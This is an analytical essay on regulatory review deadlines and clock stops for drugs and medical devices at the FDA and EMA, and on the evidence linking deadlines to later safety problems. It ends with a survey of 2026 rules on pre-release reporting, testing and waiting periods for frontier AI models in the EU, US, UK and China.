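Some studies measure a different interval. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* (Demirci, Knicley and Fiorentino, 2024) counts to approval in the United States but only to the CHMP's opinion in Europe. *Regulatory Review Duration and Differences in Submission Times of Drugs* (Vokinger, Serra-Burriel and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the clock stops. The table converts all the medians to days.

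| Source | Drugs | What the researchers counted | FDA | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Scientist | Approved 2001–2010 | Total review time | 322 | 366 |
| Lythgoe and colleagues | 89 cancer drugs, 2010–2019 | Submission to authorisation | 200 | 426 |
| Papanicolas and colleagues | 241 drugs first approved 2014–2018 | Submission to authorisation | 292 | 429 |
| Bujar and colleagues | Approved 2019–2021 | Submission to authorisation | 244 | 428 |
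| Al-Faruque | Approved in 2024 | Submission to authorisation | 356 | 430 |
| Demirci and colleagues | Drugs for rare diseases, approved in the US 2020–2023 | Submission to FDA approval or CHMP opinion | 244 | 353 |
| Vokinger and colleagues | 241 drugs approved 2011–2020 | Submission to approval, minus clock stops | 273 | 308 |

### Why the European figures disagree

From 2010 onwards, the four European medians that run from submission to authorisation all fall between 426 and 430 days. The two lower figures cover a shorter period. The 353 days for rare-disease drugs, for example, exclude the Commission's two months, which would bring the total to about 415. The rare-disease comparison also uses different sets of drugs, since the American median covers 73 drugs and the European one covers only the 39 of them that Europe also approved.

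Vokinger and colleagues reported median review times of 39 weeks for the FDA and 44 weeks for Europe, and clearly stated that they had subtracted the clock stops. Endpoints News' *US vs. Europe* opened by describing the same medians as the time "from submission to approval", without mentioning the subtraction. A reader would conclude that a typical European review takes 44 weeks, about four months less than companies and patients wait.

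Even 308 days is longer than one would expect. A review that used all 210 active days and all 67 of the Commission's days, after a 17-day validation like Rezdiffra's, would take 294 days. The extra two weeks could come from waits for the next monthly start date, slow Commission decisions early in the decade, or stops missing from the researchers' data.

According to Pink Sheet's *Watching The Clock Stop*, EMA was on average 6% slower than the FDA when clock stops were excluded and 29% slower when they were included. Vokinger and colleagues concluded that the two review systems explain the difference in speed. Once they had removed the stops, they found that EMA took a median of 3.7 weeks longer than the FDA for individual drugs, though it was at least 6.7 weeks faster for a quarter of them.

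They also found that clock stops explain about 74% of the variation in total review time. Much of this follows from arithmetic, so it is weaker evidence that stops cause long reviews than it seems. Stopped days are part of the total, and the law caps active time at 210 days, so most of the variation has to come from the stops. The figure also can't show whether the companies or the regulator made the stops long.

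Clock stops explain only part of the gap between FDA and EMA review times. About 66% of the drugs in the sample used at least one expedited route at the FDA, compared with 21% at EMA, and reviews on these routes were more than 40% shorter at both agencies. Expedited reviews are especially common for cancer drugs, which helps explain why the FDA's median review time for those drugs was only 200 days.

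The FDA took a median of 31 days less to review cancer drugs that it approved early, on limited evidence, than to review the rest. European reviews that led to the same kind of approval took 56 days longer than usual, perhaps because incomplete evidence leads the EMA to ask more questions.

### Which agency spends longer on the work?

Bujar and colleagues tried to isolate the time each agency spent on scientific assessment. Their medians were 184 days for the FDA and 218 for EMA, so EMA still looks slower, but only by about a month.

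The comparison favors the FDA more than it appears to. The FDA's assessment time is 60 days shorter than its total of 244 days, and that difference matches the length of the filing period. FDA reviewers already work on the science during those 60 days, as Bujar and colleagues acknowledge. With the filing period included, the FDA takes 244 days and the EMA takes 218.

The FDA's day count includes some applicant time, so this doesn't prove that the EMA works faster. Neither agency publishes how many hours its staff spend on an application, so active time measures how long the regulator had the dossier, not how much work the review took.

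Papanicolas and colleagues conclude that differences in when drugs become available mostly reflect when companies apply, since companies often apply to Canada, Japan and Australia many months after they apply to the FDA. In Europe, however, the length of the review contributes much more to the delay than late applications do. According to Craven (2026), in *Study*, companies applied to EMA a median of only 0.6 months after their first application anywhere. Europe authorised drugs a median of 5.2 months after the FDA, and the 4.5-month difference in review times accounts for most of that gap.

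### The applications that averages leave out

Nearly all these studies cover only approved drugs, and failed applications tend to take longer. The 16 refused applications that Pennings and colleagues studied took an average of 523 days from submission to the CHMP's negative opinion, and the fastest took 360. For approved cancer drugs, the median time to the opinion was 363 days. The gap is large, although the samples differ and this compares a mean with a median.

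Pennings and colleagues attribute the long reviews mainly to clock stops, which they say lasted 191 days on average. But that can't be the full pause for a typical refused application if EMA met its deadline. If validation takes 19 days and EMA uses all 210 of its active days, a 523-day review leaves 294 days for the stops. The 191 days may be an average for individual stops, or EMA may have overrun its deadline in some cases.

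American averages hide the drugs that needed more than one review cycle. In the 2019–2021 sample, only 14 of the 149 drugs the FDA approved had first received a complete response letter. Their companies took a median of 209 days to respond. In Europe, all 107 companies had to answer questions while the clock was stopped, and they took a median of 130 days.

The FDA's figure is a median, which depends on the middle drug, so it would barely change if those 14 companies had taken five years. If the average gap was close to the median gap, the gaps add an average of about 20 days across all 149 drugs. So nearly all European companies have a moderate wait, while most American companies have none and a few have a very long one.

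Researchers also disagree about when an FDA review starts. Trabectedin, a cancer drug, reached the European market 2,958 days before the FDA approved it, after an unsuccessful first application in the United States. Lythgoe and colleagues recorded a shorter review at the FDA than at EMA, so they must have counted from the later application. Demirci and colleagues give the FDA review of terlipressin, a drug for a kidney complication of liver disease, as 4,884 days, or more than 13 years, so they appear to have counted from the first submission.

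Similarly, the figures for Europe's accelerated route leave out the slow cases, because EMA moves any application that needs more than a month of clock stop to the standard timetable. According to CIRS, EMA approved no new active substances by the accelerated route in 2024, because every application had either switched to the standard timetable or left the process.

### Who caused the pause?

Suppose a regulator has used 190 days of a 200-day deadline and one safety question is still open. Its assessors could settle the question themselves in 20 days, and the decision would come on day 210, ten days late. Or they could stop the clock, wait 60 days for the company to answer the question, and spend five days reading the answer. The regulator would then meet its deadline, with 195 days on the clock, but the decision would come 255 days after the review began. That is 45 days later than if the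 assessors had settled the question themselves, and the 60-day wait would be recorded as the applicant's time.

The effect is weaker in Europe because EMA sends its questions in batches. A stop lasts until the company finishes the slowest answer, so one more easy question may not lengthen it. A broad question that forces the company to reanalyse a whole trial could add months, especially after day 180, when few other questions remain.

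A company can use the same rule to get a decision sooner. Suppose the review needs 200 active days and the company is waiting for a trial result that will arrive in 150 days. If it waits for the result before applying, the decision comes on day 350. If it applies at once, the regulator can review the rest of the dossier for 120 days and then stop the clock. The company sends the result 30 days later, the regulator uses its remaining 80 days, and the decision comes on day 230.

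Applying early saves the company 120 days, and patients also benefit if the trial succeeds. This is a better argument for early applications than regulators usually admit. But the regulator risks having to reinterpret the rest of the evidence when the result arrives, or wasting its first 120 days if the trial fails. The record would show only 30 days of applicant time, half as much as in the case where the regulator asked an avoidable question.

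Companies sometimes apply too early. Pennings and colleagues found applications that companies had filed before completing confirmatory analyses or fixing problems at their factories. Pennings and colleagues blame pressure from competitors and investors, and companies misjudging how ready they were. To sort pauses by cause, someone would have to read regulators' questions and companies' answers, and the best attempt at this covers medical devices rather than drugs.

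### How device reviews grew longer while the FDA met its goals

Most new medical devices that the FDA reviews reach the American market through a 510(k) submission, in which the company argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In these reviews, unlike in drug reviews, the FDA can stop the clock by sending a letter asking for additional information. The clock resumes when the company replies.

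*Medical Devices* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives an example in which the FDA sends a company a letter 31 days after receiving its submission. The company takes 61 days to answer, and the FDA decides ten days later. The decision takes 102 days in total, of which 41 count towards the FDA's goals.

GAO found that the FDA had met every goal for 510(k) submissions while the wait for a decision grew by about 60%:

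| Average 510(k) submission | Fiscal year 2005 | Fiscal year 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Days on the FDA's clock | 56 | 71 |
| Days with the clock stopped | 44 | 90 |
| Days from submission to final decision | 100 | 161 |
| Review cycles | 1.61 | 2.04 |
| Share cleared in the first cycle | 48% | 20% |
| Share reviewed within 90 counted days | 91% | 92% |

The choice of starting year makes the trend look somewhat steeper. Submissions from 2003 took 111 days, so the increase from then to 2010 was about 44%. The FDA's own time fell slightly over that longer period, from 75 days to 71, although it rose after 2005.

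For the riskiest devices, which need full approval, the count of review time could leave out some of the FDA's own work. The count ended permanently when the FDA sent a letter calling a device "approvable" or "not approvable", even if the company replied and the FDA went on reviewing. For ordinary applications of this kind, the average time to a final decision rose from 462 days for 2003 submissions to 627 days for 2008 submissions, while the counted time rose from 211 days to 264.

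A separate GAO report found a milder pattern for drugs. The FDA generally met its goals between fiscal years 2000 and 2010, but reviews became slightly longer, according to FDAnews' *GAO* (2012).

### The argument over the letters

Device makers suspected that FDA reviewers had started asking unnecessary questions. Two of the three industry groups GAO interviewed said reviewers might have become more risk-averse, or might want to stop the clock to meet their goals.

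Reviewers could phone or email the company about a problem that looked easy to fix, but the clock kept running while they waited. A formal letter stopped the clock, so a reviewer close to a deadline had a reason to send one instead.

The FDA blamed the companies in its *Analysis of Premarket Review Times Under the 510(k) Program*. Staff who hadn't worked on the reviews examined letters about 100 submissions from September 2010 and found that 83 of the submissions had at least one basic flaw, such as missing test data or inconsistent accounts of what the device was for. About half lacked an adequate description of the device. In 8% of cases, reviewers had made a new kind of request that was inappropriate.

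This is decent evidence that most letters had a reason, but it doesn't explain the increase. The FDA examined letters from 2010 and had no earlier sample, so it couldn't show that submissions had become worse. It also looked only at submissions that had received letters, and those submissions would have more flaws than the rest. The FDA was also judging its own staff in a dispute with the companies that paid its fees.

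The FDA also said that total time had grown primarily because companies were taking longer to respond, but a rough calculation from GAO's averages suggests that about two-thirds of the extra stopped time came from more pauses and a third from slower answers. A submission with two review cycles has one pause between them, so the average number of pauses rose from 0.61 in 2005 to 1.04 in 2010. Dividing the stopped days by the pauses gives about 73 days per pause in 2005 and 86 in 2010. If pauses had stayed at 73 days, the stopped time would still have risen from 44 days to about 76.

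Companies may still deserve much of the blame. The FDA studied another group of submissions with at least two letters and found that it most often sent the second because the company hadn't fully answered the first or because its answer raised a new problem. But the main question is why the FDA stopped the clock so much more often, and we can't learn that from companies' response times.

A direct test would look at when reviewers sent their letters. If reviewers used letters to protect their record of meeting the 90-day limit, letters should cluster shortly before the limit, and reviewers should switch from phone calls to letters as it approaches. GAO's yearly averages can't show this, but the FDA has the dates needed to check.

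### Should regulators answer for applicants' time?

Regulators can reasonably say that they shouldn't be judged on time they don't control. The FDA can't make a company finish its tests or hire more staff. If the FDA were judged on total time, a slow company could hurt the agency's record, and the agency would have a reason to reject an application that it could have approved after a pause. FDA officials told GAO that rejection was the only alternative to asking for more information. The extra days gave companies a chance of approval they would otherwise have lost.

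A regulator under pressure to meet a total-time target might also leave out a hard question about safety because the answer would take months, or press a company to reply before it had checked its data.

But the regulator partly controls the applicant's time, because it decides how many questions to ask, how clearly to phrase them and when to send them. In Europe, the CHMP also decides how long each stop may last, and its stricter approach to granting extra time probably shortened some of them.

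The FDA's parent department made a similar concession about devices when it told GAO that the agency and the industry shared responsibility for the longer waits and would both have to work to shorten them. Regulators aren't to blame for every stopped day, but that doesn't justify leaving those days out of the headline figure, since a regulator can publish the total without accepting blame for all of it.

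### Targets that include applicant time

Japan's regulator, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), sets its targets for total review time, which includes the applicant's time. In its plan for 2019 to 2023, it aimed to complete 80% of standard reviews of new drugs within 12 months and 80% of priority reviews within nine. An earlier plan also split the 12 months into nine for the regulator and three for the applicant.

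The median Japanese review took 1,239 days in 1998 and 531 in 2002, according to figures that Ades and colleagues collected. In 2024 it took 290 days, the shortest of the six major regulators that CIRS compared. So a regulator can count applicant time and still be fast, though the targets may not be the reason, since much of the improvement came before the recent plans.

Japan also receives many drugs late. Companies applied there a median of 727 days after their first application elsewhere, compared with 49 days for the EMA. By then they may have answered another regulator's hardest questions, so the Japanese review would start with a better dossier. Japanese patients can therefore wait years longer for a drug than American patients, even though the Japanese review is shorter.

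In the American device programme, the FDA still promises to finish its part of a review within a set number of counted days. The programme has also added goals for the total time to decision, including the days a company spends answering the FDA's questions. The FDA and the industry are jointly responsible for meeting these goals.

The two measures can still give different results. For submissions from fiscal year 2024, the FDA had met 14 review goals by September 2025 but had missed the shared goal for 510(k) submissions. Under the old system, it would have reported no missed goals. The missed goal doesn't show whether the FDA or the applicants were slow, so the FDA would still need to publish the number and length of the pauses alongside it.

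Negotiators seem to want to keep this arrangement. A draft agreement for fiscal years 2028 to 2032 retains a shared goal of 285 days for the riskiest devices, according to the consultancy Innolitics' *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V*. A shared goal lets each side blame the other for missing it, but neither can claim success while the total wait keeps growing.

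## Do deadlines change what regulators decide?

Deadlines affect when the FDA approves drugs, and approvals bunch up just before the goal date. Some researchers have linked these last-minute approvals to more safety problems later. FDA researchers dispute the link, and serious problems are too rare for the existing studies to show whether it exists.

### The choice at the end of a review

Suppose a reviewer has two weeks left and still doesn't know whether a drug damages the liver at high doses. The reviewer can try to get more time, recommend refusal, or recommend approval, perhaps with a warning on the label. In the United States, getting more time requires a major amendment from the company. In Europe, the committee can stop the clock, but it has no further stop planned after day 180.

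The reviewer could also miss the deadline, but *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay et al., 2012) argues that agencies avoid this because the penalty is quick and easy to see. The FDA risked losing the user fees that paid for its staff, whereas the harm from a hasty decision is uncertain and may take years to appear.

This explains why the FDA decides on time, but not why it would lean towards approval, since a refusal also meets the goal. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) suggest in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that outsiders judge regulators by how many drugs they approve. Companies and patients also object to a refusal immediately, while the dangers of an approved drug may stay hidden for years. But Carpenter and colleagues point out that a refusal just before the deadline often sends the work back to the company with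 little risk to the FDA's reputation.

Deadline pressure should therefore matter most when the unresolved question seems too minor to justify refusing approval. The likely result is a useful drug with the wrong dose or a missing warning, rather than a drug that the FDA should have kept off the market. In a 2003 survey by the inspector general of the FDA's parent department, FDA staff raised a similar concern, worrying that the agency rushed to finish drug labels at the end of a review.

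Deadlines may also lead regulators to seek less advice from outside experts. Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA consulted its advisory committees less often about drugs reviewed under deadlines than about earlier drugs. Among drugs with deadlines, the FDA seemed to consult the committees less often about those it approved close to the deadline, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

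### How approvals cluster before deadlines

In a 2008 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Daniel Carpenter, Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker found that the FDA approved many drugs right before the deadline, and that these drugs were more likely to face safety withdrawals and label changes later (Harvard Gazette, 2008).

The 2012 study covers 1,034 new molecular entities that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, Carpenter and colleagues estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still under review that month. The goal for standard drugs fell from 12 months under the 1992 user-fee law to 10 months in 1997, so if deadlines cause the clustering, the peak should have moved.

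The table gives their estimates for standard drugs. A figure of 1 means, in effect, that approval in a given month of review was as likely as it had been in that month before user-fee deadlines existed.

| Month of review | 12-month deadline | 10-month deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 13 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
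| 16 | 4.9 | 2.3 |

When the deadline moved from month 12 to month 10, the peak moved with it, which is hard to explain unless the deadline caused the peak. For priority drugs, which had a six-month deadline, the figure reached 17.5 in month 6 and fell to 1.5 by month 8. The estimates for single months are imprecise, and the drop after month 10 under the 10-month deadline was not statistically significant.

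Approvals can cluster near a deadline even if nobody rushed. A team that plans ten months of work will often finish in month 10, just as it would have finished in month 12 under the old deadline. The study also leaves out drugs that the FDA refused, because the agency didn't publish consistent data on them. It therefore can't show whether a deadline ever turned a refusal into an approval, which would most directly answer the question.

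### Safety problems after approval

To look for signs of rushing, Carpenter and colleagues studied what happened to 337 new molecular entities from the deadline era once they were on sale. They compared the drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before the deadline with all the others. Their models adjusted for the disease, the year of submission, priority status, the company's experience and the number of earlier drugs for the same disease.

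| Later event | Drugs approved near the deadline, relative to others | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| New boxed warning (the most serious kind on an American label) | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| End of sales of a dosage form | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The ranges follow from the study's standard errors. The range for withdrawals is wide because companies withdraw few drugs. The data are consistent with either a modest or a very large increase in withdrawals, so the 6.9 shouldn't be taken as a measure of how dangerous deadlines are.

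Carpenter and colleagues also repeated the analysis on groups of drugs matched by their characteristics. The size of the effect varied between versions, but the drugs near the deadline did not have significantly fewer safety problems in any of them.

### The FDA's reply

FDA officials challenged the 2008 paper in a letter to the same journal, and two of them later re-examined the 2012 study. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported that the study contained several clear data errors and ignored obvious differences between the drugs. After they corrected the data and adjusted for more of these differences, the link between time pressure and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

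That objection is serious because a handful of misclassified drugs could change the result for withdrawals. But an effect may still be real even if the result is no longer statistically significant.

FDA researchers also looked more broadly at which features of a drug and its review predict safety problems. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, used an internal FDA database of 219 new drugs submitted after November 1997 and launched before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new boxed warnings. Neither trial size nor how close the approval came to the goal date predicted these events.

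With so few withdrawals, the study could easily have missed a real effect. For example, if the FDA had approved a quarter of the drugs near the deadline, that group would account for about three of the 11 withdrawals if the deadline made no difference, and about four if it doubled the risk of withdrawal.

Schick, Miller and colleagues concluded that reviewers can't detect these problems before approval and so might not be able to avoid them with the data they have. If that is right, a longer review wouldn't help. But the study tested only characteristics that are easy to count, so it doesn't rule out that a reviewer with another month would have found more in the dossier.

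Nicholas Downing and colleagues reached a result closer to Carpenter's. They followed about 220 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. According to a BMJ summary, the FDA approved just under a quarter of them within 60 days of the deadline. These products later had safety events nearly twice as often as the rest. Only three of the 123 events in the study were withdrawals, so this finding mostly concerns new warnings.

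The association has appeared in more than one dataset, but it depends on which drugs and events researchers include. A moderate increase in later warnings is plausible, but the evidence for more withdrawals is much weaker.

### Are drugs near the deadline different?

Even a solid association between approval near the deadline and safety problems wouldn't show that the deadline caused the problems. Reviewers can approve a straightforward drug early, while a drug with a worrying side effect takes longer and reaches the deadline. Drugs approved near the deadline would then have more safety problems even if nobody hurried.

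If difficulty were the whole explanation, drugs that the FDA approved after the deadline should do at least as badly as those approved just before it. Carpenter and colleagues grouped these late approvals with the early ones for comparison, so their main result doesn't show how the late approvals did on their own. They also compared drugs approved near the deadline with drugs that took about as long to review before the user-fee deadlines existed, and the results still supported their argument. This second comparison is better evidence against the difficulty explanation, though drugs and safety monitoring both changed between the two periods.

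In the FDA's data, priority drugs were 3.5 times more likely than other drugs to receive a new boxed warning. Mezher (2017) reports in *FDA Officials* that the researchers noted doctors accept more risk from drugs for serious diseases. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for priority status, so this difference alone can't explain their result.

The main models had no similar adjustment for how many patients took each drug. A rare side effect may never be detected in a drug with 1,000 users, but it probably will be in one with a million. If the FDA worked hardest to meet its deadlines for drugs with large expected markets, those drugs would receive more warnings simply because more people used them.

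### Approvals at the end of the month and the year

Regulators also bunch approvals around calendar dates unrelated to the review clock. Cohen and colleagues examined 3,312 American applications approved from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 approvals in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15% of the American approvals and 21% of the others, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. In the United States, the last ten days of a month had 45% more approvals than other ten-day periods.

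American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian approvals in the week before Lunar New Year. Approvals elsewhere did not rise before either holiday. The FDA reports its approvals for a year that ends in September, so an annual target wouldn't explain the surge in December. Cohen and colleagues think regulators like to finish pending work before a break.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than similar drugs approved at other times, in both the United States and the EU. The US estimate was only marginally significant once the model compared drugs for the same disease from the same year. Drugs approved at the end of a month had about 24% more reports in the United States but only 8% more in the EU.

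Doctors, companies and patients file these reports when they suspect a drug did harm, so there are more reports about widely used drugs. Cohen and colleagues adjusted for how widely Americans used each drug, and the pattern remained. They had no usage data for Europe.

Regulators did not seem to save difficult drugs for December, since the drugs approved that month were no more novel in their chemistry or biological target than the rest. Companies did not seem to time risky applications for a hurried year-end review either, since drugs whose normal goal date fell in December had no more adverse effects than others. Drugs approved in unusually busy Decembers had more reports of adverse effects than those approved in other Decembers, which is consistent with rushed work.

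The European dates are a weakness. Outside the United States, the researchers used the day a database first listed a drug as registered or launched. Companies decide when to launch a drug, so some of the December surge may have nothing to do with regulators. The EMA's committee also gives its opinions at scheduled meetings, so decisions can cluster within a month even if reviewers aren't rushing.

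Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The lower figure comes from about 18,500 extra adverse-effect reports in the United States and the EU, of which 7.6% would involve a death. This assumes that every extra report results from a hasty review and that every reported death was caused by the drug, and both assumptions are doubtful. The estimate also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. The researchers acknowledge that if regulators are usually too cautious, faster reviews could do more good than harm, though that would not justify being less cautious only in December.

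### Do pauses and extensions relieve the pressure?

The argument for allowing a pause is that a reviewer who can stop the clock doesn't have to choose between approving a drug with an open question and refusing one that may be good. Carpenter suggested in 2008 that a more flexible approval process might make drugs safer, according to the Harvard Gazette.

A European clock stop helps most when assessors need information from the company. It helps less when they are behind on their own work, because the clock resumes where it stopped. If a company takes two months to answer its second list of questions, the assessors still have 30 days to finish once the clock restarts. They can catch up on other parts of the dossier during the pause, but only if they aren't busy with other medicines.

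An American extension also gives the reviewers more time, but it may only delay the rush. In the table of standard drugs, approvals rise again about three months after each deadline, in months 15 and 16 under the 12-month deadline and in month 13 under the 10-month one. Priority drugs show the same pattern, with the figure rising from 1.5 in month 8 to 9.7 in month 9. An extension for a major amendment lasts three months, so these second peaks probably include drugs whose goal dates the FDA had moved.

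None of these studies compares reviews with clock stops to reviews without them. Cohen and colleagues found similar December effects in the United States, where the clock keeps running during drug reviews, and in Europe, where it stops. This suggests that clock stops don't remove the urge to finish work before the holidays. The findings don't show whether clock stops reduce the pressure of a formal deadline, because the researchers didn't measure the stops and the two systems differ in many other ways.

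Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of pause, in which drugs approved in a busy period would go into a "holding tank" for a final check, for example in early January, before they reached the market. The regulator could clear its backlog without making a hurried decision final. But patients would wait longer, and if the same team did the check, it might be reluctant to overturn its own decision.

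Researchers could test the value of clock stops by comparing the later safety of medicines reviewed in Europe before and after the CHMP began to apply its limits on extra time strictly in 2024. The median time from approval to a first safety event in Downing's study was 4.2 years, and many of the medicines that EMA reviewed under the stricter policy reached the market only in 2025, so a useful comparison is unlikely before about 2030.

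## What deadlines apply to reviews of frontier AI safety today?

In the EU, the UK and the United States, no law makes a developer wait for government approval before it releases a frontier AI model. Most existing deadlines apply to developers, who must file reports around the time of release or soon after an accident. China, however, requires companies to register before they offer generative AI to the public. In June 2026, the US government kept two American companies' models off the open market for two to three weeks, without a published timetable.

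### A duty to report and a duty to wait

Drug companies have both a duty to report and a duty to wait. A duty to report means that a company must submit a document by a certain date, but can release its product whatever the recipient thinks of the document. Under a duty to wait, the company can't release the product until a regulator has decided or a set period has passed.

A review clock works only if the developer has to wait for the review before releasing its model. Suppose a developer files its safety case on 1 March, the regulator needs 60 days to read it, and the developer needs 30 days to answer a question. If the developer has to wait, it can release the model on 30 May at the earliest. If it only has to report, it can release the model on 1 March, and people will have been using it for 90 days by the time the regulator reaches a conclusion. Stopping the clock would then give the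 developer a reason to answer slowly, because it earns money from the model in the meantime. Madrigal had a reason to answer quickly, because it couldn't yet sell its liver drug in Europe.

Reports can still be useful when no waiting period applies. The legislative findings in *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), the state's frontier AI law, describe reporting as a way for the government to monitor and respond to dangerous capabilities as they emerge.

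The table compares the main rules:

| Rules | What the developer provides | When | Who receives it | Must the release wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A report on the model's risks | By release, or up to 15 business days later | The EU's AI Office | No |
| California's SB 53 | A transparency report | By release | The public | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework and incident reports | Incidents within 72 hours | The public and the state | No |
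| US executive order of June 2026 | Access to the model, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Federal agencies | No |
| British testing agreements | Access to the model, if the developer agrees | Before release | The AI Security Institute | No |
| China's 2023 measures | A security assessment and a registration | Before a public launch | The Cyberspace Administration | Yes |

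None of the Western rules gives the government a deadline for deciding whether a model is safe enough.

### Europe's model reports

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is one voluntary way to comply. Signatories must write a safety report on each model before putting it on the market. According to the law firm BCLP, the report covers how the company identified and analysed the risks and what it did about them.

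The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, should receive the report by the day of release. But the code lets a company send the full report up to 15 business days (three weeks) after release if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim version without delay. The interim version has to explain why the company decided to go ahead.

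The AI Office has no deadline for reading the report, and the company can release the model without waiting for a response. If the AI Office finds a serious problem, the Commission can order the company to restrict or recall the model, a power it has had since August 2026. This resembles a drug regulator's power to withdraw a medicine, except that the model doesn't need approval before release.

### State laws and incident deadlines

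California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report on their websites by the time they deploy a new model, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains. No state official has to approve the report.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This duty can cover models that a company never releases, which a review tied to release dates would miss.

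New York and Illinois have also passed their own laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws and California's as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law may matter most for now. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the state's choices in implementing it to affect AI rules elsewhere.

The strictest deadlines concern accidents. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Under the EU rules, according to BCLP, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines apply to the company and start only after something has gone wrong. The nearest equivalent for medicines is reporting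 side effects after approval.

### The American 30-day window

The main federal text is the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", who get early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The framework covers only models with advanced hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which ones qualify, using a classified test. The order specifies that this part of it authorises no mandatory licence or preclearance.

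The 30 days limit how long the government has access to the model and are not a deadline for completing a review. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could hand over its model ten days before release and still comply. EU drug law, by contrast, normally requires at least 80 days of scientific analysis. The order also doesn't require the government to reach a decision when the access period ends, so the developer can release the model without one.

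A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) added that it was unclear who would count as a trusted partner. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the 30-day period pauses when a developer takes a week to fix a technical fault or answer a question.

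The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models, which it accepts would take extra time. If the 30-day limit did not change, the agencies would have to share those days with the new assessors.

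### Testing agreements in the US and the UK

The US government also tests models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* reported agreements under which developers would regularly give CAISI pre-release versions. Days after the June order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. If so, outsiders can no longer see CAISI's conclusions or check how long its evaluations take.

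Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement too, and the government doesn't want to make testing compulsory. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that in a BBC interview on 6 December 2026, business secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests. Reynolds argued that most frontier development happens in the United States and China, so Britain could lose access to foreign models if it passed such a law. That worry is reasonable for a medium-sized market acting alone, but much less so for the United States, where many of the developers are based.

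### China's registration before launch

China places the clearest duty on companies to wait for a review. The Cyberspace Administration's 2023 measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must complete a security assessment and register, which in practice it does before launch. The measures set no time limit for the assessment.

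The checks focus heavily on content the service might show its users, including politically sensitive material. They offer little guidance on how to review a model that might help with a cyberattack or resist human control. They also don't apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

### Two American models that had to wait

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models, in June 2026. On 12 June the US government used export control powers to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

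According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the method was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

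The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The models had been offline for 19 days. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The order signed ten days before the directive gave the government no power to approve models, but it left in place older powers that were enough to impose the controls.

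The Trump administration asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners before its general release, the first such request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a limited preview by 26 June and described its situation as voluntary. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reported that the White House cleared the wider launch after technical testing and that OpenAI scheduled it for 9 July. The preview lasted about two weeks.

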